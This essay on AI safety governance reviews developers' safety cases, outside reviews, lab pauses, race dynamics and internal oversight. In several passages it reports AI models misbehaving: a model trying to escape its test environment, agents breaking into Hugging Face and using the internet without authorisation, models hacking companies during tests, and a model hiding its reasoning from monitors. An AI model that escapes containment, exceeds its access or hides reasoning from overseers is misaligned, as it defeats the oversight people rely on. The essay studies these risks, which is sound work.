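Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 sets out its argument as numbered claims. The first concerns what to expect before any tests, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing coherently or subtly misaligned models. The second is that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent aims and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. The third is that Opus 4.6 could not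 have undermined that assessment, partly because it was not reliable enough on complex tasks.

The third claim addresses the obvious objection to the second, that a misaligned model might have faked its results. But it does so by arguing that the model is unable to fake them, and that argument weakens as the model becomes more reliable.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version of the report from 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and found most of the evidence clearly presented. However, it considered several of the sub-claims weak, and its agreement rested partly on the weeks that Opus 4.6 had already been in use without a major incident. Those weeks of use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came after Anthropic decided to release the model, so they couldn't have justified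 the release. A government also can't treat METR's agreement as an endorsement of Anthropic's argument, because METR reached the same conclusion partly on different grounds.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026. According to METR (2026), Anthropic argues in one section that there is very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published that May, the reviewers said they did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". They pointed out that Anthropic had used a survey of a kind that earlier METR research had shown was hard to get well-calibrated answers from. They also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up AI research before fully automating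 it. The argument also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

Evidence for the missing possibility emerged six months later. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. On 5 November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR believes AI accounts for much of the speedup. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Research had therefore sped up well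 before full automation. The February conclusion concerned Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so this doesn't refute it, but a similar argument about a newer model would have to address this evidence.

Anthropic has also changed its rating of the risk from misalignment, from "very low" in an earlier system card to "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. It has disclosed that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of test runs (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*). The new rating suggests that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but doesn't show by how much. In the earlier example of a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as success would be good, a government could tolerate a risk of about 0.1 percent. One official might take "very low" to mean one in a million and another might take it to mean one in a hundred,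 and only the first would be acceptable.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic wrote its reports about models it had already trained. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before they start or continue a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and graders score the results. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that a model could do damage before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

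The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. People and AI agents would check the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating. Developers would track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training could not proceed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on it may learn to hide things from monitors. Developers would repeatedly attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

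In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes OpenAI's management rules. Once a training team has finished its safety case, a member of another team writes a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case in performance reviews.

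If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. This would support the third sub-claim in the invented example, because M would stop even if the person on call were asleep. Developers must also be ready to pause every affected run if they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. The company would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation.

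The dissent rule is probably the most useful of these, because it assigns someone to look for defeaters. If it works, the objections can lead to a veto. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will notice it, but colleagues who read the same document may well miss the same flaw. Outsiders also can't yet tell how the rules work in practice, because OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them.

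Mowshowitz thought full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was, but he did not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about the reliance on listing risks one by one. He also wanted any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. Otherwise a company could conclude that a model had no bad aims when it was waiting for a better opportunity.

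OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company combines its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on security and on restricting what models can reach during training "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It now trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors every internal use in which models have access to tools.

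This is a sensible response to uncertain alignment, but it works best while a model is contained. OpenAI says that alignment and system-level controls become more important as models gain broader access, so the company has to depend more on alignment just as a model moves into wider use, where an error could do more damage. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI does require a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so alignment has to be good enough by then for the access the model will get. A government would want to see the evidence for that judgement.

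Like Pachocki, Altman believes that no lab has solved alignment. He told Fortune that he got nervous when he heard rumours of people who thought they had solved it well enough to keep training because their model was "a nice guy" (Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*).

### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Testing how it copes with a bird strike is one step among many. AI safety cases, by contrast, mostly concern the moment of deployment, and present a system as safe because its developer cannot find anything wrong with it.

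Feakins and colleagues also find gaps in the arguments. One published AI safety case presents evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic if it causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made.

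Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. A team whose job is to argue that its model is safe may well stop looking for signs that it isn't. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout a system's life, which is much of what Greenblatt wants.

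David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier launches at OpenAI before he resigned, reached similar conclusions from experience. He wants AI laboratories to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe, and to hire people from industries that already work this way, Asianet Newsable reports.

The criticism only partly applies to the two companies. Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 starts with how the model was likely to turn out, including the incentives in its training, and only then turns to tests. OpenAI's guidelines apply during training and require a team to examine the training data and graders. But they leave out later stages, and the engineers would want one case that covers a system from design to retirement, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

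The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because AI developers understand much less about what they build. They could record every decision in a training run and still not know what aims the model had acquired. The paper accepts that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly when there is this much uncertainty about a system. A full record of development would still help investigators after a failure and would expose careless decisions.

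British safety regulation requires engineers to make any risk they can't remove "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Hardly any effort would then be disproportionate, so the rule would give a developer no point at which to stop. The rule also lets the "risk owner" decide when to stop. For a frontier model that would normally be the company, although most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe have no connection with it.

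### What a government can conclude from a developer's own case

A company will rarely publish a safety case that concludes its own product is dangerous, so a government learns very little from the conclusion alone. Suppose companies would produce a reassuring case for 95 percent of the models they can control and 70 percent of those they can't. By Bayes's rule, a reassuring case multiplies the odds of control by 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4. If a company tries to write one and can't, that multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. A government would therefore learn much more from asking for a safety case and not getting one than from getting one.

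Admissions against a developer's own interest are also more informative than reassurances. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from writing that it could not yet fully rely on alignment, and neither did Anthropic from replacing "very low" with "low". A company might make such admissions to seem honest or to encourage regulation that would also bind its rivals. Still, it would be odd for a government to trust a developer's alignment methods more than the developer does.

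The sub-claims are more useful to a government because outsiders can test them one at a time. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo found that only one claim failed, OpenAI would know where to look. If Apollo confirmed each claim with 95 percent confidence, its confidence that all four hold would be about 81 percent, as in the invented example, unless the claims were strongly connected. The fourth claim currently looks the most doubtful, given how well Astra could hide its reasoning when researchers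 told it to.

Outsiders can test a claim only if they see the evidence for it. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's many redactions to METR's November report make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. The second is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a government that can protect secrets. A minister who reads only the redacted version has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. Even METR's reviewers had to assume in the 2025 pilot that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and they did not think their methods would withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

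Where the law requires developers to undergo audits, officials could ask for the missing evidence. They could also write the top claim themselves, specifying the model, the period, the kinds of failure and the highest acceptable probability, so that a developer could not simply call the risk "very low".

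## What a lead over rivals adds

A lead over rivals is poor evidence that developers can control what they build, but it may give them time to learn how. A developer that is well ahead can take some of the time it needs to fill gaps in its safety case without losing first place. A company's or country's safety lead is the number of months it is ahead and could spend on safety work.

### Saving time until it is worth most

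Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and greatly speed it up, leaving very little time to align each generation before the next arrived. A country well ahead could then slow down, move people and computers to alignment, and still finish first. If it was only a month or two ahead, its leaders would feel they had to keep going whatever their safety researchers told them. This strategy doesn't depend on a treaty or on trusting the rival, so it suits officials who expect Beijing to break any promise it makes.

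A country might also have reason to save its lead for later instead of slowing down at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then could barely act coherently in the world or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers far more, so a month of safety work is worth more now than it was then.

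The value of a lead depends on how a country gets it. Suppose a company hurries, reaches a dangerous level of capability six months early, and then waits six months before going further. The next, more dangerous system still arrives on the original date. Researchers get six months with a stronger model instead of weaker ones, which may be better, but they have no more time in total, and they have less if rivals hurry in response. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's example induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

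A lead gained by slowing the rival down avoids this drawback. Anthropic attributes the democracies' advantage in computing power partly to American export controls. If the controls delay Chinese developers by six months, the United States gains six months without building anything sooner.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models when a team will use its lead to make its AI safer. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

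A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own choice, the leader's level of safety is

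> s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

If enmity is total, the second team has nothing to lose by taking risks and drops all its precautions. The leader can then slow down for safety by exactly the size of its lead without falling behind. If enmity is half as strong, the second team would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly, and the leader can slow down twice as much for safety. This is Aschenbrenner's argument, with the addition that a lead allows more safety when the rivals hate each other less.

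The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. For total enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 2, the table shows the winner's level of safety, again with a maximum of 1, and the average risk of disaster.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ / (ne) | 0% | 60.0% |
| Its own capability | c / (ne − e + 1) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
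| Everyone's capability | Δ / e | 41.7% | 67.2% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. The average gap between the best two teams is μ / (n + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. Halving the enmity reduces the risk in the bottom row from about 42 to 23 percent with two teams, and from about 67 to 45 percent with five.

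More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows nothing about these capabilities chooses its precautions for an average race. But some races will be close, and a team that knows it is only just ahead has to give up nearly all of its precautions to stay there.

Real developers differ from the teams in the model. Some safety work pays for itself, since customers prefer an agent that does what they ask. Other safety work does slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models do. Unlike the teams in the model, real developers can also make agreements, and governments can stop them.

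The model is too optimistic in one respect, because its teams know exactly how much safety their precautions provide, while real developers have to guess. Those who underestimate the danger will take fewer precautions and move faster, so the winner is more likely than the average competitor to have underestimated it.

### How far ahead anyone is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about four months to a year. They don't all measure the same thing.

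| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress (May 2026) | 4 months | The lag of open models, which anyone can download |
| The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese models, on cybersecurity tasks only |
| Dario Amodei (November 2026) | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | American companies' lead over Chinese models |
| President Trump (September 2026) | About a year | The whole country's lead |

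Many of the best open models are Chinese, so Epoch's figure is a reasonable guide to the national gap. But Chinese companies may have better models they have not released. The two estimates based on measurement are lower than the two from a president and a chief executive.

The leading companies are much closer to one another. First place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. If the leading company stopped for two months, it would probably be behind another company when it started again.

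The national lead therefore can't be spent by one company. Suppose that a country is eight months ahead of its rival and has three leading developers. B is one month behind A, and C is two months behind A. If A stops for six months and the others carry on, B reaches A's old position after one month and keeps going. The country's most capable model arrives one month later than it would have, and A has fallen to third place. In general, if each company's rate of progress stays the same,

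> national delay = the smallest value, among the companies, of (its pause + its distance behind the leader).

To delay the frontier by six months, A must stop for six months, B for at least five and C for at least four. The time a country gets for safety depends on the least patient among its developers near the frontier.

By August 2026 all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a letter about it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet when OpenAI slowed some of its training that month, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman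 endorsed the call, saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*).

A government that cites its national lead as a reason for confidence should be able to say how it would get all its leading companies to slow down together. Without a way to do this, the lead gives the country more time only if those companies all happen to choose caution at the same time.

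### The time that companies have spent

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some time for safety in 2026.

| Step | What stopped or waited | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its model Mythos | 4 months |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days at most |
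| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to build more capable ones | 14 days per model |

The longest of these is the least relevant to loss of control. In October, Amodei told critics that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). In the same defence, he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*). Holding back a release reduces misuse and gives outsiders time to prepare, but a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so Anthropic may have kept making progress during those four months.

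OpenAI's two-week pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, was narrower than many headlines suggested. OpenAI said that it did not cover all research, training or products. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers tested safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI said that the wider security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

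The second pause followed an agent's unauthorised use of the internet during training. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV Profit dates the incident to 20 September, which would mean a pause of at most 11 days. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, which would still mean at most 29 days.

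OpenAI's two pauses were long enough to repair faults that engineers had already found, but too short for much new alignment research, which OpenAI didn't present as their purpose. The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most valuable training at short notice and survive, which is useful evidence for a government that might order such a pause.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the general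 release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another.

The 14-day rule may matter more in the long run, because it applies to the process that Aschenbrenner worried about. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable, and researchers can examine it during that time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company produced four such models a year, 14-day waits would total eight weeks, and 90-day waits would take up almost the whole year. A legal minimum would also solve much of the problem with companies A, B and C, since none of them could gain by skipping the wait.

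### A pledge that depends on being ahead

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company has no significant lead over its competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises the reasoning: if one laboratory stops while its rivals race on, the world ends up less safe.

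The reasoning can be sound for one company but lead to a bad result when several adopt it. Suppose two developers are equally advanced, both lack adequate safeguards, and both follow the same policy. Neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, although each would be willing to if the other did. Since the leading developer has changed about every seven weeks, the condition for pausing will rarely be met.

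A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic by arguing that stopping alone is a bad bet if AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does. The arithmetic is right, but every company can make the same argument about itself. If five companies each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong, and a government can't tell which by asking them.

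OpenAI has promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. The promise doesn't mention a lead over rivals. However, OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and its judgement could change if a rival was about to overtake it.

Anthropic's delay in November went further than its policy required, if Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In August, Axios reported, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, but by the end of November it had decided that its next model needed a higher standard of alignment and security.

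Outsiders have had to take the length of the delay on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. One LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway. However, a month before the essay, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share prospectus that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month, and misleading investors carries a legal risk. Anthropic therefore probably delayed something, but the prospectus doesn't show how much sooner the next model would otherwise have arrived.

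Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, the episode would weaken the case of a company that told its board it could not delay by six weeks.

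### Whether the time would be enough

Amodei believes that spending "an extra year or two" on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. It would take nine delays as long as his own company's to add up to one year, and 17 to add up to two.

Nobody knows how long the necessary safety work would take, but an invented example shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the work takes 24 months on average, and that in each month it has the same chance of being finished, however long researchers have already spent on it. The time needed then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and the chance that a lead of L months is enough is

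> P(the work takes no longer than L) = 1 − exp(−L / 24).

| Time spent on the work | Chance that it is finished |
|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6% |
| 6 months | 22% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 63% |
| 6 years | 95% |

A six-month lead, roughly what the United States may have, would be enough 22 percent of the time. This result depends heavily on how long the work takes on average. If the average were only three months, the same lead would be enough 86 percent of the time.

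A lead has some value even if it will probably be too short to finish the extra work. Suppose a developer has a 60 percent chance of keeping control without that work and a 99 percent chance if it finishes. Spending six months on the work raises the overall chance to about 69 percent. Any government should want that improvement, but a failure chance of about 31 percent is too high to justify confidence in the developer.

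In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he thinks a lead of a few months would not be enough. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. They also can't rely on testing and repair alone, because a misaligned model might hide its faults. Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and he isn't sure a decade would be enough for human researchers alone.

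If he is right about the repeated stops, the table above overstates how often a short lead is enough. Suppose the work still takes 24 months on average but consists of two consecutive stages averaging 12 months each. Both stages would have to go unusually well for the work to finish early, and a six-month lead would be enough only 9 percent of the time. With four stages averaging six months each, the figure falls to 2 percent.

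The available time may be longer than the measured lead. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. A follower can learn from published research and train its models on the answers of better ones. But if American companies stopped today, Chinese developers could keep learning from existing research and models until they had nearly caught up, and would slow down only then. A country that paused might therefore avoid being overtaken, but it would lose most of its lead. That might satisfy a government that wants time for safety, but not one that values the lead for its own sake.

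### Theft and hidden progress

All these calculations assume that a leader knows how far ahead it is and will keep its lead unless it stops. But theft could end a lead overnight. A rival that copied the weights of the best American model would gain the benefit of years of training, and the American developer would lose its reason for thinking it could wait.

In the invented example, suppose a rival has a 3 percent chance of stealing the model each month, and a theft ends the pause. The chance of finishing the work then falls from 22 to 20 percent in a six-month pause, and from 63 to 48 percent in a two-year pause. The longer a country plans to wait, the more it needs to spend on guarding what it already has. Because a model can't be stolen before it exists, this supports Anthropic's decision to improve its security before pretraining.

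Uncertainty about a rival's progress makes it harder for a government to decide how long to wait. Suppose American officials estimate their lead at six months, but it is equally likely to be two months or ten. To be sure of not being overtaken, they can wait only two months, which gives them an 8 percent chance of finishing the safety work. If they wait the full six, they have an even chance of being four months behind when they start again. Public measurements can't establish the size of the lead, because organisations such as Epoch can test only the models they can access, and a rival may not release its best one.

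In the race model, knowing more about a rival can make matters worse, because a team that learns the race is close will drop its precautions. But teams in that model learn only how capable the others are. They cannot see that a rival has slowed down and slow down in return. For two companies that would each stop if the other did, the most useful thing to know would be whether the other has slowed down, and a company's own announcement is poor evidence of that.

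## Oversight inside the companies and inspection by the state

A government that can't rely on a company's announcements needs another way to find out what the company is doing. The first person to notice a dangerous fault in a model is usually an engineer. The news must pass through managers, executives and a board before it reaches the government, and each of them can withhold it, delay it or make it sound less serious.

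### How NASA lost its engineers' warnings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report on how likely people at NASA had thought such a loss was. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 flights, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

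The engineers based their figures on experience. One safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and choosing and inspecting parts with special care might have reduced that to below 1 in 100. NASA's management argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

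NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing at least two over that many flights was about 39 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or may have believed their own figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. An official who hears a reassuring briefing from an AI company can't easily tell whether its managers are exaggerating, are out of touch with their engineers, or are right.

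The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the objection. In 2003, while *Columbia* was in orbit with a damaged wing, engineers asked for pictures of it and managers cancelled the request.

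An invented example shows how little a government can learn from hearing nothing. Suppose an engineer finds a serious fault, and the news has to pass from the engineer to a manager, then to the chief executive, the board and finally a minister. If each of the four hand-offs succeeds 80 percent of the time, the chance that the minister hears is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. A minister who thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a fault, and then heard no warning, should still put it at

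> (0.1 × 0.59) / (0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9) ≈ 6.2 percent.

If the engineer could report directly to a government inspector, with the same 80 percent chance of success, silence would lower the figure to 2.2 percent.

Someone has to filter the concerns engineers raise, because many come to nothing and no minister could read them all. At NASA, the people who filtered them also had to keep to a launch schedule.

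### From the engineer to the board

Warnings inside an AI company often start with an automated system. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so at first no one had a warning to pass on.

An engineer who notices a problem also has to be willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but the dismissals could discourage warnings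 even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees act on what they believe happened.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The listed recipients for these reports are the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. The list doesn't include private evaluators, so an engineer who reports a fault to METR instead of the attorney general may have less protection.

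The dissents and vetoes in OpenAI's September guidelines should make it harder for managers to drop a concern, at least during training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, leaves more to discretion. Staff must write down why they consider a model's remaining risk acceptable, but the framework says only that OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for their opinion. It applies to OpenAI's released models and covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around its overseers. It also describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

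The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Christiano joined in September, sits above the managers. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. This power is real but limited, because directors learn most of what they know from executives, and a model can do harm inside a company long before anyone asks the board about a release.

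The committee can now also hear from outside evaluators. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can take disputes directly to the committee, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. The directors will therefore have at least one account of the company's tests that no manager has edited.

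### Models at work before their safeguards

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that much of the danger comes before release. Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that in some cases the companies had not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this was potentially a factor in recent incidents, though he named none. He also said that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how they have been using the model. Both men have worked with people at the companies. A day earlier they had published a paper on automated AI research whose co-authors included OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

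The companies had already admitted part of this. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. (Classifiers are filters that detect and block dangerous requests.)

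Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, since a filter that blocks hacking would keep them from measuring how well the model can hack. But this doesn't justify leaving the model unmonitored. A monitor that only observes wouldn't interfere with the measurement, and a model without its filters needs closer monitoring than the public version.

OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), published three weeks before the briefing, that for Astra the company introduced monitoring of entire runs, including the model's written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Chan's warning therefore describes OpenAI's practice in the summer better than its stated policy in the autumn. Officials would still need someone to check that staff follow the policy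 when they are in a hurry.

An outside evaluator would have to be inside the company early in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the failure arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, and testing the model alone would not reveal, for example, whether the company's monitors cover every use or what staff do when a monitor raises an alert.

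### Evaluators inside the companies

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as a pilot, which covered one month. In September, Amodei promised to go further by embedding evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

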